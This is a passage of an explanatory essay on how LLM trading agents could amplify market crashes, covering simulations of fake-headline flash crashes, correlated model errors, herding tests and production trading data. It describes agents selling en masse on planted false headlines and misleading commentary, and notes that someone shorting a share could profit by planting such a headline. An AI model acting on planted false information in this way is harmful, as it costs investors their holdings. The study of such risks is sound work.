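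They also replayed four real hoaxes. One was the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold everything every time they saw it. Another was a false report from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 96% of cases, whereas Luna almost always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. People also sell on false news, as the Emulex case shows. Luna's answers suggest that models differ in gullibility more than the SEC headline results alone imply.

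### The simulated market

The simulated market trades a single share for one hour, in steps of one second. The share's fundamental value is $100 throughout, so any lower price is a mistake by the market. Three things move the price:

- **Orders.** Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004 in a calm market, so selling 300 shares at once costs 12 cents. This price impact rises up to fivefold with the volatility of the last minute, to imitate the way buyers withdrew in 2010.
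- **Value traders.** They buy whenever the price is below $100 and sell whenever it is above. For each dollar of mispricing they trade 80 shares a second, so at $95 they buy 400 shares a second.
- **Random noise** of about a cent a second.

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides once every 240 seconds, the decision time measured for TradingAgents. The agents' decisions are staggered so that they don't all fall in the same second. At each decision, an agent buys or sells with the probabilities its model showed in the snapshots, and any sale is placed as one order.

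Wang and Saxena introduced one of three shocks ten minutes into the hour. The fake SEC headline reached about 93% of agents and by itself lowered the price by 0.1%. A sell program of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered it by 2.6% without agents. An "outside crash", a sell program of 220,000 shares over five minutes, lowered it by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

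### A crash from one headline

When the market held 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in only 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% for 150 agents and to 92% for 200. Rates for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. With 300 or more agents, every run ended in a flash crash, whichever model was used.

In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 until the agents' orders arrived four minutes after the headline. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. Across such runs, the agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below value, and the investors lost 5.2% of their holdings on average. Anyone who had sold the share short and then planted the headline could have profited without hacking any of the agents.

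Wang and Saxena checked that the result didn't depend on replaying stored answers. They had Luna decide live for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that other agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with stored answers.

### Selling speed against absorption

A simple sum shows why four minutes of thinking gives so little protection. Suppose somebody sells at a steady rate. The price falls until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells, so

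fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80.

The share is worth $100, so each dollar is one percent of its value. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares in total. The headline reaches 14 in 15 of the agents, who sell about 112,000 shares.

| Shock | Shares sold | Time | Shares per second | Fall from the sum | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell program, no agents | 120,000 | 600 s | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
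| Outside crash, no agents | 220,000 | 300 s | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| Headline, 400 DeepSeek agents | 112,000 | 240 s | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The sum works well for the two sell programs but is far too low for the agents. The gap matters just as much with 200 agents, where the sum gives a fall of only $2.92, too small to count as a flash crash. Wang and Saxena attribute the crashes to agents selling whole positions in single orders, all within one decision cycle, which is faster than the value traders can buy. Two of their variations fit this explanation. The 200 agents never crashed the market when each split its sale into four equal orders, or when the price impact stayed at its calm level instead of rising with volatility.

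In this sum, the fall depends on how long the group's orders take to arrive, not on how long each agent thinks before it acts. If 400 agents all think for ten minutes and then sell within the same minute, they sell 2,000 shares a second and the sum gives a fall of $25. If they start at the same time but their orders arrive evenly over ten minutes, they sell 200 a second and the fall is $2.50. Delays protect the market only if they differ from agent to agent and so spread out the selling. The big seller of 2010 wasn't especially fast either, as its program took about 13 minutes to sell its first 35,000 contracts.

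### Falls that the agents did not start

The agents could also deepen a price fall that other traders' selling had started. The ordinary sell program lowered the price by 2.6% on its own, but it led to a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. The program's sales pushed some accounts into loss, and DeepSeek tends to sell once an account is losing and the price is falling. Gemini agents did some buying as the price fell, yet 800 of them still caused a flash crash in 92% of runs. Luna agents ignored the price and made no difference.

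DeepSeek agents also deepened the outside crash, from 9.2% without them to 13.8% with 200 of them, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. With 800 Gemini agents, the crash reached only 11.6%. These results are less certain than the headline result because they depend on how often a model sells on price alone, which Wang and Saxena estimated from nine answers per market state. When they redrew those answers at random 30 times, the crash with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%, but the share of sell-program runs that crashed with 800 Gemini agents ranged from 0% to 100%.

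Faster agents did more damage. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%, because they sold into the fall sooner. The same sum gives a rough check. Assume that every agent sells once within a single cycle, while the program is still selling its 733 shares a second:

| Decision cycle | Agents' sales per second | Fall from the sum, including the program | Fall in the simulation |
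|---|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 500 | $15.42 | 17.3% |
| 120 s | 1,000 | $21.67 | 24.6% |
| 60 s | 2,000 | $34.17 | 35.9% |

The match may be partly luck, since not every DeepSeek agent sells when the price falls. But it suggests that slowness helps to the extent that it spreads out the selling. Agents that take four minutes to decide are less dangerous than agents that take one, but they could still nearly double the size of a crash like that of 2010.

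Such a cascade also ends on its own, because an agent that has sold its whole position has nothing left to sell. This allowed the simulated price to recover within the hour, as value traders kept buying throughout.

### Conditions that weaken the result

Wang and Saxena varied one setting at a time, using DeepSeek's behaviour. The table gives the share of headline runs that crashed and the depth of the outside crash with 400 agents. Most figures come from 30 runs each, so the standard result differs slightly from the 92% above.

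| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each agent has its own cycle, 60 to 600 s | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Five investor personas | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
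| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |

Varying the agents' decision cycles made the biggest difference after the headline. It is also the most realistic of the changes, because real agents don't share a clock, but 600 agents with varied cycles still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Real orders could be spread over a much longer or shorter time than in the simulation. Robinhood customers who approve each trade themselves would spread the orders over hours, because they look at their phones at different times of the day. But a standing instruction to check the market every morning could bring many agents to the same share within the same minute, which the varied cycles in the simulation rule out.

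The personas were sentences in the instructions that made the investor a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree or a day trader. With them, DeepSeek sold after the headline in 67% of cases instead of 100%, because the savers and value investors held on. But Luna agents, which never amplified the sell program without personas, turned it into a flash crash in every run when 400 of them had personas, because the momentum traders sold when prices fell.

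It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. Wang and Saxena made the market 2, 5 and 10 times deeper by adding value traders and cutting the price impact in proportion. The number of agents needed to cause a crash in nearly every run rose by the same factor, for example from 300 to 1,500 in a market five times as deep. They point out that 1,500 is only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

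That comparison makes the danger look closer than it is. Each simulated agent holds 300 shares at $100, or $30,000 in a single company, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held less than about $1,700 in total. Together, the 1,500 simulated agents would hold $45 million in one stock, equal to up to 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. A crash on this scale is more plausible today in a very thinly traded share or a small cryptocurrency. The danger could grow even without more accounts if customers trust their agents with more money.

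### What the simulation leaves out

In the standard simulation, nobody steps in to stop trading, and no company denies the false story. A quick denial could shorten a crash, although Emulex lost its $2.2 billion in only 16 minutes. The result also depends heavily on the number of value traders, who are the only outside buyers. Halving their number doubled the outside crash from 9.2% to 18.4%, before any agents were involved. Gao and colleagues' model of the 2010 flash crash was similarly sensitive to the number of such buyers.

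The simulated value traders also know that the share is worth exactly $100. Real buyers who read that a company's accounts are under investigation don't know whether the share is worth $100 or $60, and many would wait. The simulated market may therefore have more buyers than a real one would after this kind of news. Wang and Saxena also tested true news, by lowering the share's value by 8%. The 400 agents then pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, so they overreacted to accurate information as well.

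Wang and Saxena's market has no order book. It imitates the withdrawal of intermediaries through rising price impact, and *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a similar rule. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) models the withdrawal directly, in steps of a tenth of a second. Each market maker cancels its orders once volatility passes its own threshold, so the makers leave one after another as the price drops. Of 500 simulated runs, 17.6% crashed. The language model made no trades. It only suggested how each kind of trader might behave before the runs began, so the simulation shows how quickly buyers can disappear rather than how slow agents behave. A sale that reaches the market during such a withdrawal would do more damage than the same sale a minute earlier.

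Borrowed money could add another round of selling. The simulated market in *CrashGym* (2026) includes a trader who buys with borrowed money and has to sell when losses push its collateral below the required level. Wang and Saxena's investors own their shares outright, so a falling price never forces them to sell.

A simulation of a single stock can't show how selling spreads from one market to another, as it did through arbitrage in 1987 and 2010. It also can't show how trading in other markets can support the price, for example when investors sell a different stock to buy the one that has suddenly become cheap.

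**Agents that estimate value.** The snapshots contained prices and sometimes a headline, but nothing about what the company was worth. With better information, language-model agents can steady a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which prices followed the true value more closely as language-model traders replaced traders who buy and sell at random, as long as the information the language models shared was accurate. The agents in Wang and Saxena's headline runs shared false information.

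The simulated agents follow fixed probabilities and do not learn from experience. An agent that had lived through a few such crashes might learn to hold until the price recovered, which would make the next crash smaller. It might also learn to sell before the others, as some traders did in 1987. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) analyses traders who follow the herd and cut their holdings by a fixed amount in every losing period. A trader who cuts a quarter of a full position each time has no position left after at most four losing periods, so its own trouble is brief. But more herding made the periods of stress longer for the market as a whole.

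## Do agents built on the same few models make the same trades?

In the simulated crashes, a false headline did so much damage because nearly every agent sold in response, and mixing models from three companies hardly changed that. Real agents may act less alike. The portfolio insurers of 1987 sold together because they used the same formula, and anyone who knew it could calculate the coming sales.

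Language-model agents may share no such rule, yet two customers who give their agents quite different instructions can still end up with similar trades. The agents may run the same model, run different models trained on much the same text, or receive the same news on the same morning. Moving some customers to another provider helps if the model is the problem, but not if every model receives the same false story. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change the model while keeping the news the same, then change the news while keeping the model the same.

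### The risk floor

Like the orders in the crowding example, mistakes cancel out almost completely if they are independent and much less if they are correlated.

Suppose that each of *N* agents makes an error with variance *σ*² (the average squared size of the error), and that the errors of any two agents have correlation *ρ*. The crowding formula gave the typical size of a group's total order as *σ* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*). Squaring this and dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the group's average error:

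*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²(*N* − 1)/*N* = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

As the group grows, the first term on the right shrinks because individual errors cancel. The second term, *ρσ*², stays the same, so adding agents cannot reduce risk below that level.

Jillian Ross and four colleagues at MIT and Harvard estimated both terms for language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. A single model's error had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so *ρ* was about 0.48. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

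| Number of agents | Variance of the average error | Variance if the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

The first eight agents provide most of the available benefit, and the next 92 add almost nothing. The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so even an unlimited number of agents would reduce it only from about 0.145 to 0.10, or by 31%.

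The same problem can arise inside one firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents. Its designers warn that if all the agents share a language model, what looks like diversification across 21 methods can become "a single hidden bet". They suggest using several models and mixing the agents with optimisation programs that don't use a language model.

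### Seven models and 64 scenarios

The estimate of *ρ* comes from an experiment in which Ross and her colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between the price and the fundamental value, the recent price trend, the volatility, and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then removed the part of its trading that the value gap explained, since buying a share because it is worth $120 and trades at $100 is not an error. They treated the remainder as the error and compared it across all 21 pairs of models.

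Pairs of more capable models had more similar errors. This held for two measures of capability, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning and a public site where people vote between models' answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* therefore argues that spreading agents across more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

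That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent. If the weakest model traded erratically, all six of its pairs would combine low capability with low correlation, and that one model would produce much of the trend. The evidence on providers is even weaker. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to show anything but a very large effect.

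The remainder also isn't always a mistake. If analysts turn pessimistic and every model sells a little, the method records a correlated error, even when the analysts are right. Two people who read the same opinions would probably show some correlation too, as would two written rules that follow price trends. The experiment included neither, so we can't judge from it whether 0.48 is high for traders who see the same information.

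A higher correlation also doesn't always mean a higher floor. Suppose one group of models has a variance of 0.030 and a correlation of 0.3, while a more capable group has a variance of 0.018 and a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives both groups a floor of 0.009. The researchers acknowledge that the floor rises only if the correlation grows faster than the variance shrinks, but they report one floor for all the models together. Their panel supports the claim that better models make more similar errors, but it doesn't yet show that better models make a riskier crowd.

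### Accurate and misleading information

The simulated market in which Ross and her colleagues' agents priced better than random traders had a single asset, whose fundamental value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each run used copies of one model alongside the random traders. The models differed in how hard they traded on a gap between price and value:

| Model | Response to the value gap | Remaining pricing error with agents only |
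|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The order is the reverse of the models' general capability because the more capable ones traded more cautiously. The task was easy, since each agent received a slightly noisy estimate of the asset's value. A one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have beaten random traders, perhaps by as much. The comparison included no such program, so it shows that the agents can use a good estimate, but not whether they use it better than older algorithms.

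In a second experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, the agents still kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. When all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure, the pricing error grew with the number of agents. In markets made up entirely of agents, it was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% for all three models under the mixed commentary to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

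This result is mostly about shared information. Any trader who believed the commentary, human or model, would have valued a $100 asset at $70 to $80 and sold until the price got there. Each market also contained only a single model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the commentary better.

*Fin-Bias* (2026) tested how often models followed fake analysts' ratings when judging shares. They did so about 30% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 10% to 60% across models. This suggests that misleading commentary would move some agents much more than others, unless nearly all of them ran the most susceptible model.

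Accurate shared information can also make agents more alike. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked four models for investment advice on behalf of many different clients. Web search made each portfolio more diversified, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients, apparently because the searches kept returning the same popular products.

### Shared mistakes outside finance

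Larger datasets exist for other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, which fits the trading experiment.

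Here, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies did, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The second set had 60,726 pairs of models, enough to detect even a small effect. The trading experiment had only 21, so it may have missed a real but modest effect of shared providers.

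The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Also, if the answer key has an error, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

Forecasting is closer to trading, since both involve uncertain future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in an earlier study. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who know nothing and give every event a 50% chance will make identical errors without influencing each other. The human range also comes from different questions, so the gap between models and people is probably smaller than it looks, though only a large adjustment would close it.

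### Why different models might think alike

Ross and her colleagues suggest two possible causes of the correlation but test neither. Models that learn from overlapping text may pick up the same patterns, or companies may push their models towards the same style of answer by training them on human preferences.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation. Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the one that a person or a scoring program preferred. The study compared versions of the same open model from before and after this step, on questions with one true and one false answer. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Since the versions differed only in that training step, it very likely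 caused the increase. However, the test questions were about popular misconceptions, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison on trades.

The same experiments help to separate the effect of a shared model from that of similar training. Copies of one model had an average error correlation of 0.68, whereas different companies' models had 0.40. Ross and her colleagues' framework splits an agent's error into a part that everyone shares, a part that only agents on the same model share, and a part of its own. On these figures, the three parts account for 40%, 28% and 32% of the variance. If a large population divides evenly among *M* models, a fraction 1/*M* of all pairs use the same model, so the floor as a share of one agent's variance is about

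0.40 + 0.28/*M*.

The figure is 68% with one model, 54% with two and 47% with four, and it never falls below 40%. Adding a second model helps more than adding all the later ones would. Begin and colleagues found that adding copies of the same model, from 5 up to 40, did not improve a group's accuracy. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. This helps nearly as much as adding a second model and costs almost nothing.

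### Models that trade differently

In an auction, models from the same company can behave very differently. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price and eleven sellers a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. Over five rounds, they could post offers or accept each other's. If everyone who could gain from trading did so, there would be six trades a round at about $2.00. Smith's human traders got close to this without knowing each other's limits.

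The researchers ran ten markets for each model. These are the averages for the fifth round:

| Traders | Trades | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 3.5% | – |

The models mostly improved on the best offer by one cent at a time. Gemini's agents accepted a deal once buyers and sellers were about $0.50 apart, while GPT-5.4's agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed, and many rounds ended before they had traded. GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller and cheaper model, did best. The human results come from Smith's original experiment, not from a new group using the same software, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with people.

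Other studies found differences between agents. *TrustTrade* (2026) compared trading agents with different models, designs and data sources, and found that they often made different decisions in identical market conditions. In *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025), twelve models built share portfolios. All cited similar principles, including diversification across sectors, but applied them differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different providers differed in how willingly they cooperated in strategic games.

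These differences don't contradict the risk floor, because correlation doesn't measure the size or style of a response. If one model sells 50 shares on bad news and another sells 300, and both buy on good news in the same proportion, their orders are perfectly correlated. Gemini can be quick to accept a deal and GPT-5.4 slow while both misjudge an asset in the same direction. Evidence that some models buy when others sell would weaken the case for a floor. The earlier snapshot experiment found a little of this, as Gemini often bought after a price fall when DeepSeek sold.

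### Do language models copy other traders?

Traders can also come to resemble each other by herding, which means ignoring their own information to follow others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) compared herding by language models with herding by 32 finance professionals in London who had taken part in a published 2009 experiment.

In that experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another, and each sees the earlier trades and the current price, which starts at 50. In one version, the price adjusts fully to every trade, so following your own hint is always the best strategy. The professionals planned to follow their hints in 46% of decisions and the models in 61%.

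In the other version the price adjusts slowly, because the dealer who sets it doesn't know whether anybody has information. After several purchases the price can be too low even in the view of a trader with an unfavorable hint, so copying the crowd makes money. The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions. The models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon, never herded, although it would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions. They followed their hints 97% of the time.

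In one example, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A Claude 3.7 agent reasoned that a bad hint left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so the expected value was 30 and it should sell. The agent ignored the other traders, whose earlier purchases were also evidence. Including that evidence raised the expected value to 83.

Hansen and Lee suggest that markets with more such agents could have fewer bubbles. They add that a trading firm would tune its agents for profit, and the agents herded in 47% of decisions once they were told when herding was profitable. The experiment also reveals little about agents that have the same information, because it gave each agent its own hint. Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI agent in the real world, where almost everything it reads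 is public. Agents that ignore each other but interpret the same news in the same way will make the same trade without herding.

In Hansen and Lee's experiments, when the price was 30 at one point, every Claude 3.5 agent decided not to trade on a bad hint because each had made the same calculation. Another test used red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the usual Western convention. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Amazon's Nova Pro mostly coped. If customers had been split among the four models tested, some of their trades would have been wrong, but if everyone had used Claude 3.5, all of them would have been. These models are now well behind the best available, and the newest of the four, Claude 3.7, was not misled by the colours.

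### One model, thousands of accounts

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed two trading platforms that their own company ran. On the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. All used the same Qwen model, but each owner chose settings for risk, trade size and frequency, and could also write a strategy.

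On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two accounts' holdings, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the 21 days. Some overlap was inevitable because only 12 tokens were on offer, and it would have grown anyway because the platform occasionally removed the weakest token. These conditions do less to explain why so many accounts bought the same token within an hour. But 93% of all trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, so some agents were often buying while others sold.

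The same model can give different answers to the same situation. In a test that replayed each recorded market situation three times and required the models to pick a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice between repeats in 35% of cases, and two newer Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. This much randomness would stop most groups of agents from trading alike, unless something they all see leads them to the same choice.

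On the second platform, agents made similar trades because they saw the same screen. The software showed each agent nine of about 100 assets: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most traded. Agents chose one of these for 46.5% of their new positions, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. The third-biggest riser, which was on the list, was bought 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not, though the two were otherwise much alike. Agents on any model would probably lean towards what the screen showed them, so a regulator looking for crowding would need to examine the software around the model as well as check which model the agents use. The effect is also easier to remove than a shared habit of reasoning, because the developer can give each agent a different list.

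### Which models turn up to trade

Agents split evenly among several models may still not produce a mix of orders, since an agent that holds has no effect on the price. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 agents, five each on small open models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and the French company Mistral. They changed only the wording of a company announcement.

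Adding explanatory text to a factual notice of layoffs raised the Mistral agents' trading rate from 14% of their opportunities to 75%. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, though they made up a third of the agents in both cases. Across 30 markets, the whole group went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales. Rewording an announcement about raising money also changed which models traded, but the changes offset each other, and net sales only went from 26 to 29.

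After that second announcement, agents in all-Mistral markets only bought and agents in all-Qwen markets only sold, every time. In just four of the 30 mixed markets did all trades go in the same direction. The choice of model decided the direction of the trade here, so mixing models can make their trades offset each other. The layoff and fundraising experiments show who trades and in which direction, but not how far the price would move, because each agent could trade at most five shares at a time against a large stock of standing orders.

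Li and Bandyopadhyay then ran a larger test whose analysis they had fixed in advance. For six new events, they added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts and changed nothing else. On average this moved 21% of trading decisions from one model to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. Which model gained was predictable in only half of the events. The mixture of models active at any moment therefore depends partly on how a company or news agency words its announcement, so you can't work it out by counting the installed models.

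## Does similar behaviour lead to mass selling, as it did in 1987 and 2007?

Agents that think alike don't necessarily sell together. If a thousand agents prefer Microsoft to ExxonMobil, they buy Microsoft and sell ExxonMobil, and the market as a whole hardly moves. In 1987, a formula rather than an opinion determined when portfolio insurers sold. In 2007, the first of the quantitative funds to sell apparently did so because of a sudden need to cut positions.

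Kohli built a simulated market to find out what might cause mass selling by agents that manage private clients' savings. In the simulation, the cause was mostly the automatic risk rules placed around the agents' opinions, and these rules resemble those of 1987.

### From an opinion to an order

The simulated market has 20 shares, whose underlying returns come from real American companies between 1990 and 2022. Agents hold 5% of the market in the standard setting. Each agent looks after one client's savings in four steps:

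1. **View.** The agent forecasts returns. Part of its forecast is common to every provider's model, part is peculiar to its own provider's model, and part reflects the client. It also expects recent trends to continue.
2. **Allocation.** Each client keeps a long-run proportion of wealth in shares, between 30% and 90%. The agent leans towards the shares it likes best. It revises this choice only when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after a large market move.
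3. **Risk check.** Every day, automatic rules decide whether the client should hold less in shares.
4. **Execution.** The agent trades immediately to reach the new allocation.

The computer draws these agents' views at random instead of getting them from language models, with correlations based on measurements of real models. The simulation can therefore show what happens when correlated opinions and automatic rules act on the same accounts, but nothing new about how language models behave.

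For comparison, Kohli simulated an older kind of automated adviser with identical views. It reviews each client once every 21 trading days and applies the risk check only then. It reviews about one client in 21 each day, so its sales after a shock are spread over a month.

### Two rules that sell after a fall

Half of the agents use a volatility target, which sells some of a client's shares when the market becomes more volatile. Suppose a client has $6,000 of a $10,000 portfolio in shares and a target of 12% volatility a year. Shares normally have a volatility of about 1.2% a day, or 19% a year. The portfolio's volatility is then about 11.4%, which is below the target, so the rule does nothing.

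Then the market falls 6% in one day. The agent's estimate of the variance gives 6% of the weight to the latest day and 94% to the previous estimate:

0.94 × 1.2² + 0.06 × 6² ≈ 3.5

The square root gives a new daily volatility of about 1.9%, which puts the portfolio's volatility at nearly 18% a year. To get back to 12%, the agent has to multiply the client's proportion of shares by 12/18, which cuts it from 60% to about 40%. The shares are now worth $5,640 out of $9,640, so it sells roughly $1,750 of them. Every agent estimates volatility the same way, so the other agents with volatility targets reach similar conclusions on the same day.

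Another 30% of the agents use a drawdown cut. They halve a client's holding of shares when the portfolio falls more than 15% below its highest value, and restore it once that loss has shrunk to 7.5%. A client with 90% in shares reaches the trigger after the market falls about 17%, and a client with 60% in shares reaches it after a fall of 25%.

Both rules make sense for a single client, as portfolio insurance did for a single pension fund. The volatility target differs from the 1987 formula because it responds to sudden moves, so a market that loses 10% through many small daily falls may not trigger it.

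### How many independent investors?

Kohli expressed the similarity of the agents' views as an effective number of independent investors. This is the number of investors, each making up their own mind, whose average view would vary as much as the average view of the whole crowd of agents. It depends on three quantities:

- *h* is the proportion of the variation in views that comes from the individual client. Kohli sets it at 0.4.
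- *ρ* is the correlation between models from different providers. The value of 0.48 comes from the trading experiment by Ross and her colleagues that estimated the risk floor.
- *H* is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider, which equals the sum of the providers' squared market shares. One chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide consumer usage in September 2026, which gives an *H* of 0.66 for the consumer market.

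Two clients of the same provider have views with a correlation of 1 − *h*, or 0.6. For clients of different providers, the correlation is (1 − *h*)*ρ*, or about 0.29. Averaging over all pairs gives (1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*). For a very large crowd, the effective number is one divided by this average:

1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

| Market | *H* | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
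| Consumer chatbots | 0.66 | 1 / (0.6 × 0.823) | 2.0 |
| Models bought by businesses | 0.28 | 1 / (0.6 × 0.626) | 2.7 |
| Perfect provider diversity | 0 | 1 / (0.6 × 0.48) | 3.5 |

Millions of clients would thus have about as much variety of opinion as two people, and spreading them over countless providers would raise that only to three or four. This result depends heavily on the assumed value of *h*. If clients' own circumstances accounted for 90% of the variation in views, the effective number in the consumer market would be 12. At 20%, it would be 1.5.

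### Market-wide falls came from the rules

Kohli measured how far the agents' own orders pushed the whole market down over five days. When agents held 1% of the market, this fall exceeded 0.62% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%.

Agents that checked risk every day and traded at once made the tail fall 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the periodic adviser did. Both held identical views, so the difference came from when they traded and from clients' habit of consulting their agents after big moves. The ratio is imprecise. With agents at 5% of the market, three simulated runs gave 1.82 ± 0.79.

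The tail fall did not rise with provider concentration, and was about the same whether all agents used one provider or had fully independent views. When agents acted on their views more forcefully, it was larger with independent views (2.05%) than with a single provider (1.44%). Kohli traces this difference to how the model turns orders into prices. The difference largely disappeared when price impact was proportional to order size.

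Shared opinions cause a different kind of trouble from shared risk rules. Most of the agents' opinions were about which shares would do better than others, so acting on them moved money between shares. When agents acted more strongly on their opinions, the largest five-day distortions in the relative prices of shares grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, while the tail fall for the whole market barely changed. This looks a lot like what happened in August 2007.

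Kohli estimated *g*, the further fall that each 1% fall triggers, at only 0.06, even in a harsh version of the model where price impact was proportional, every agent used a risk rule and agents held 20% of the market. The agents' sales were mostly a response to turbulence that would have happened without them. In this model, the danger is mainly crowding, where many agents react to one signal, and much less a speed cascade, where their sales trigger more sales.

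### Past crashes with agents added

Kohli replayed the actual daily returns of the 20 shares during past crises and added agents that held 10% of the market.

| Episode | Actual fall | Change with agents | Change with agents and three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 0.7 points deeper |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 1.1 points shallower |
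| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 0.3 points deeper |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2022, slow decline | 17.8% | 0.2 points shallower | 0.2 points shallower |

The 2020 figure is 858 basis points (8.58 percentage points), which would have turned a fall of about 40% into one of 48%. Volatility rose very quickly that spring, so the rules triggered heavy selling as the market fell. In the long decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back as volatility subsided, before the market reached its lowest point.

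Ten percent of the American share market is worth several trillion dollars, while Robinhood's agentic accounts held a little over $250 million in October. The replay models a possible future. It also assumes that other investors would have traded exactly as they did in 2020.

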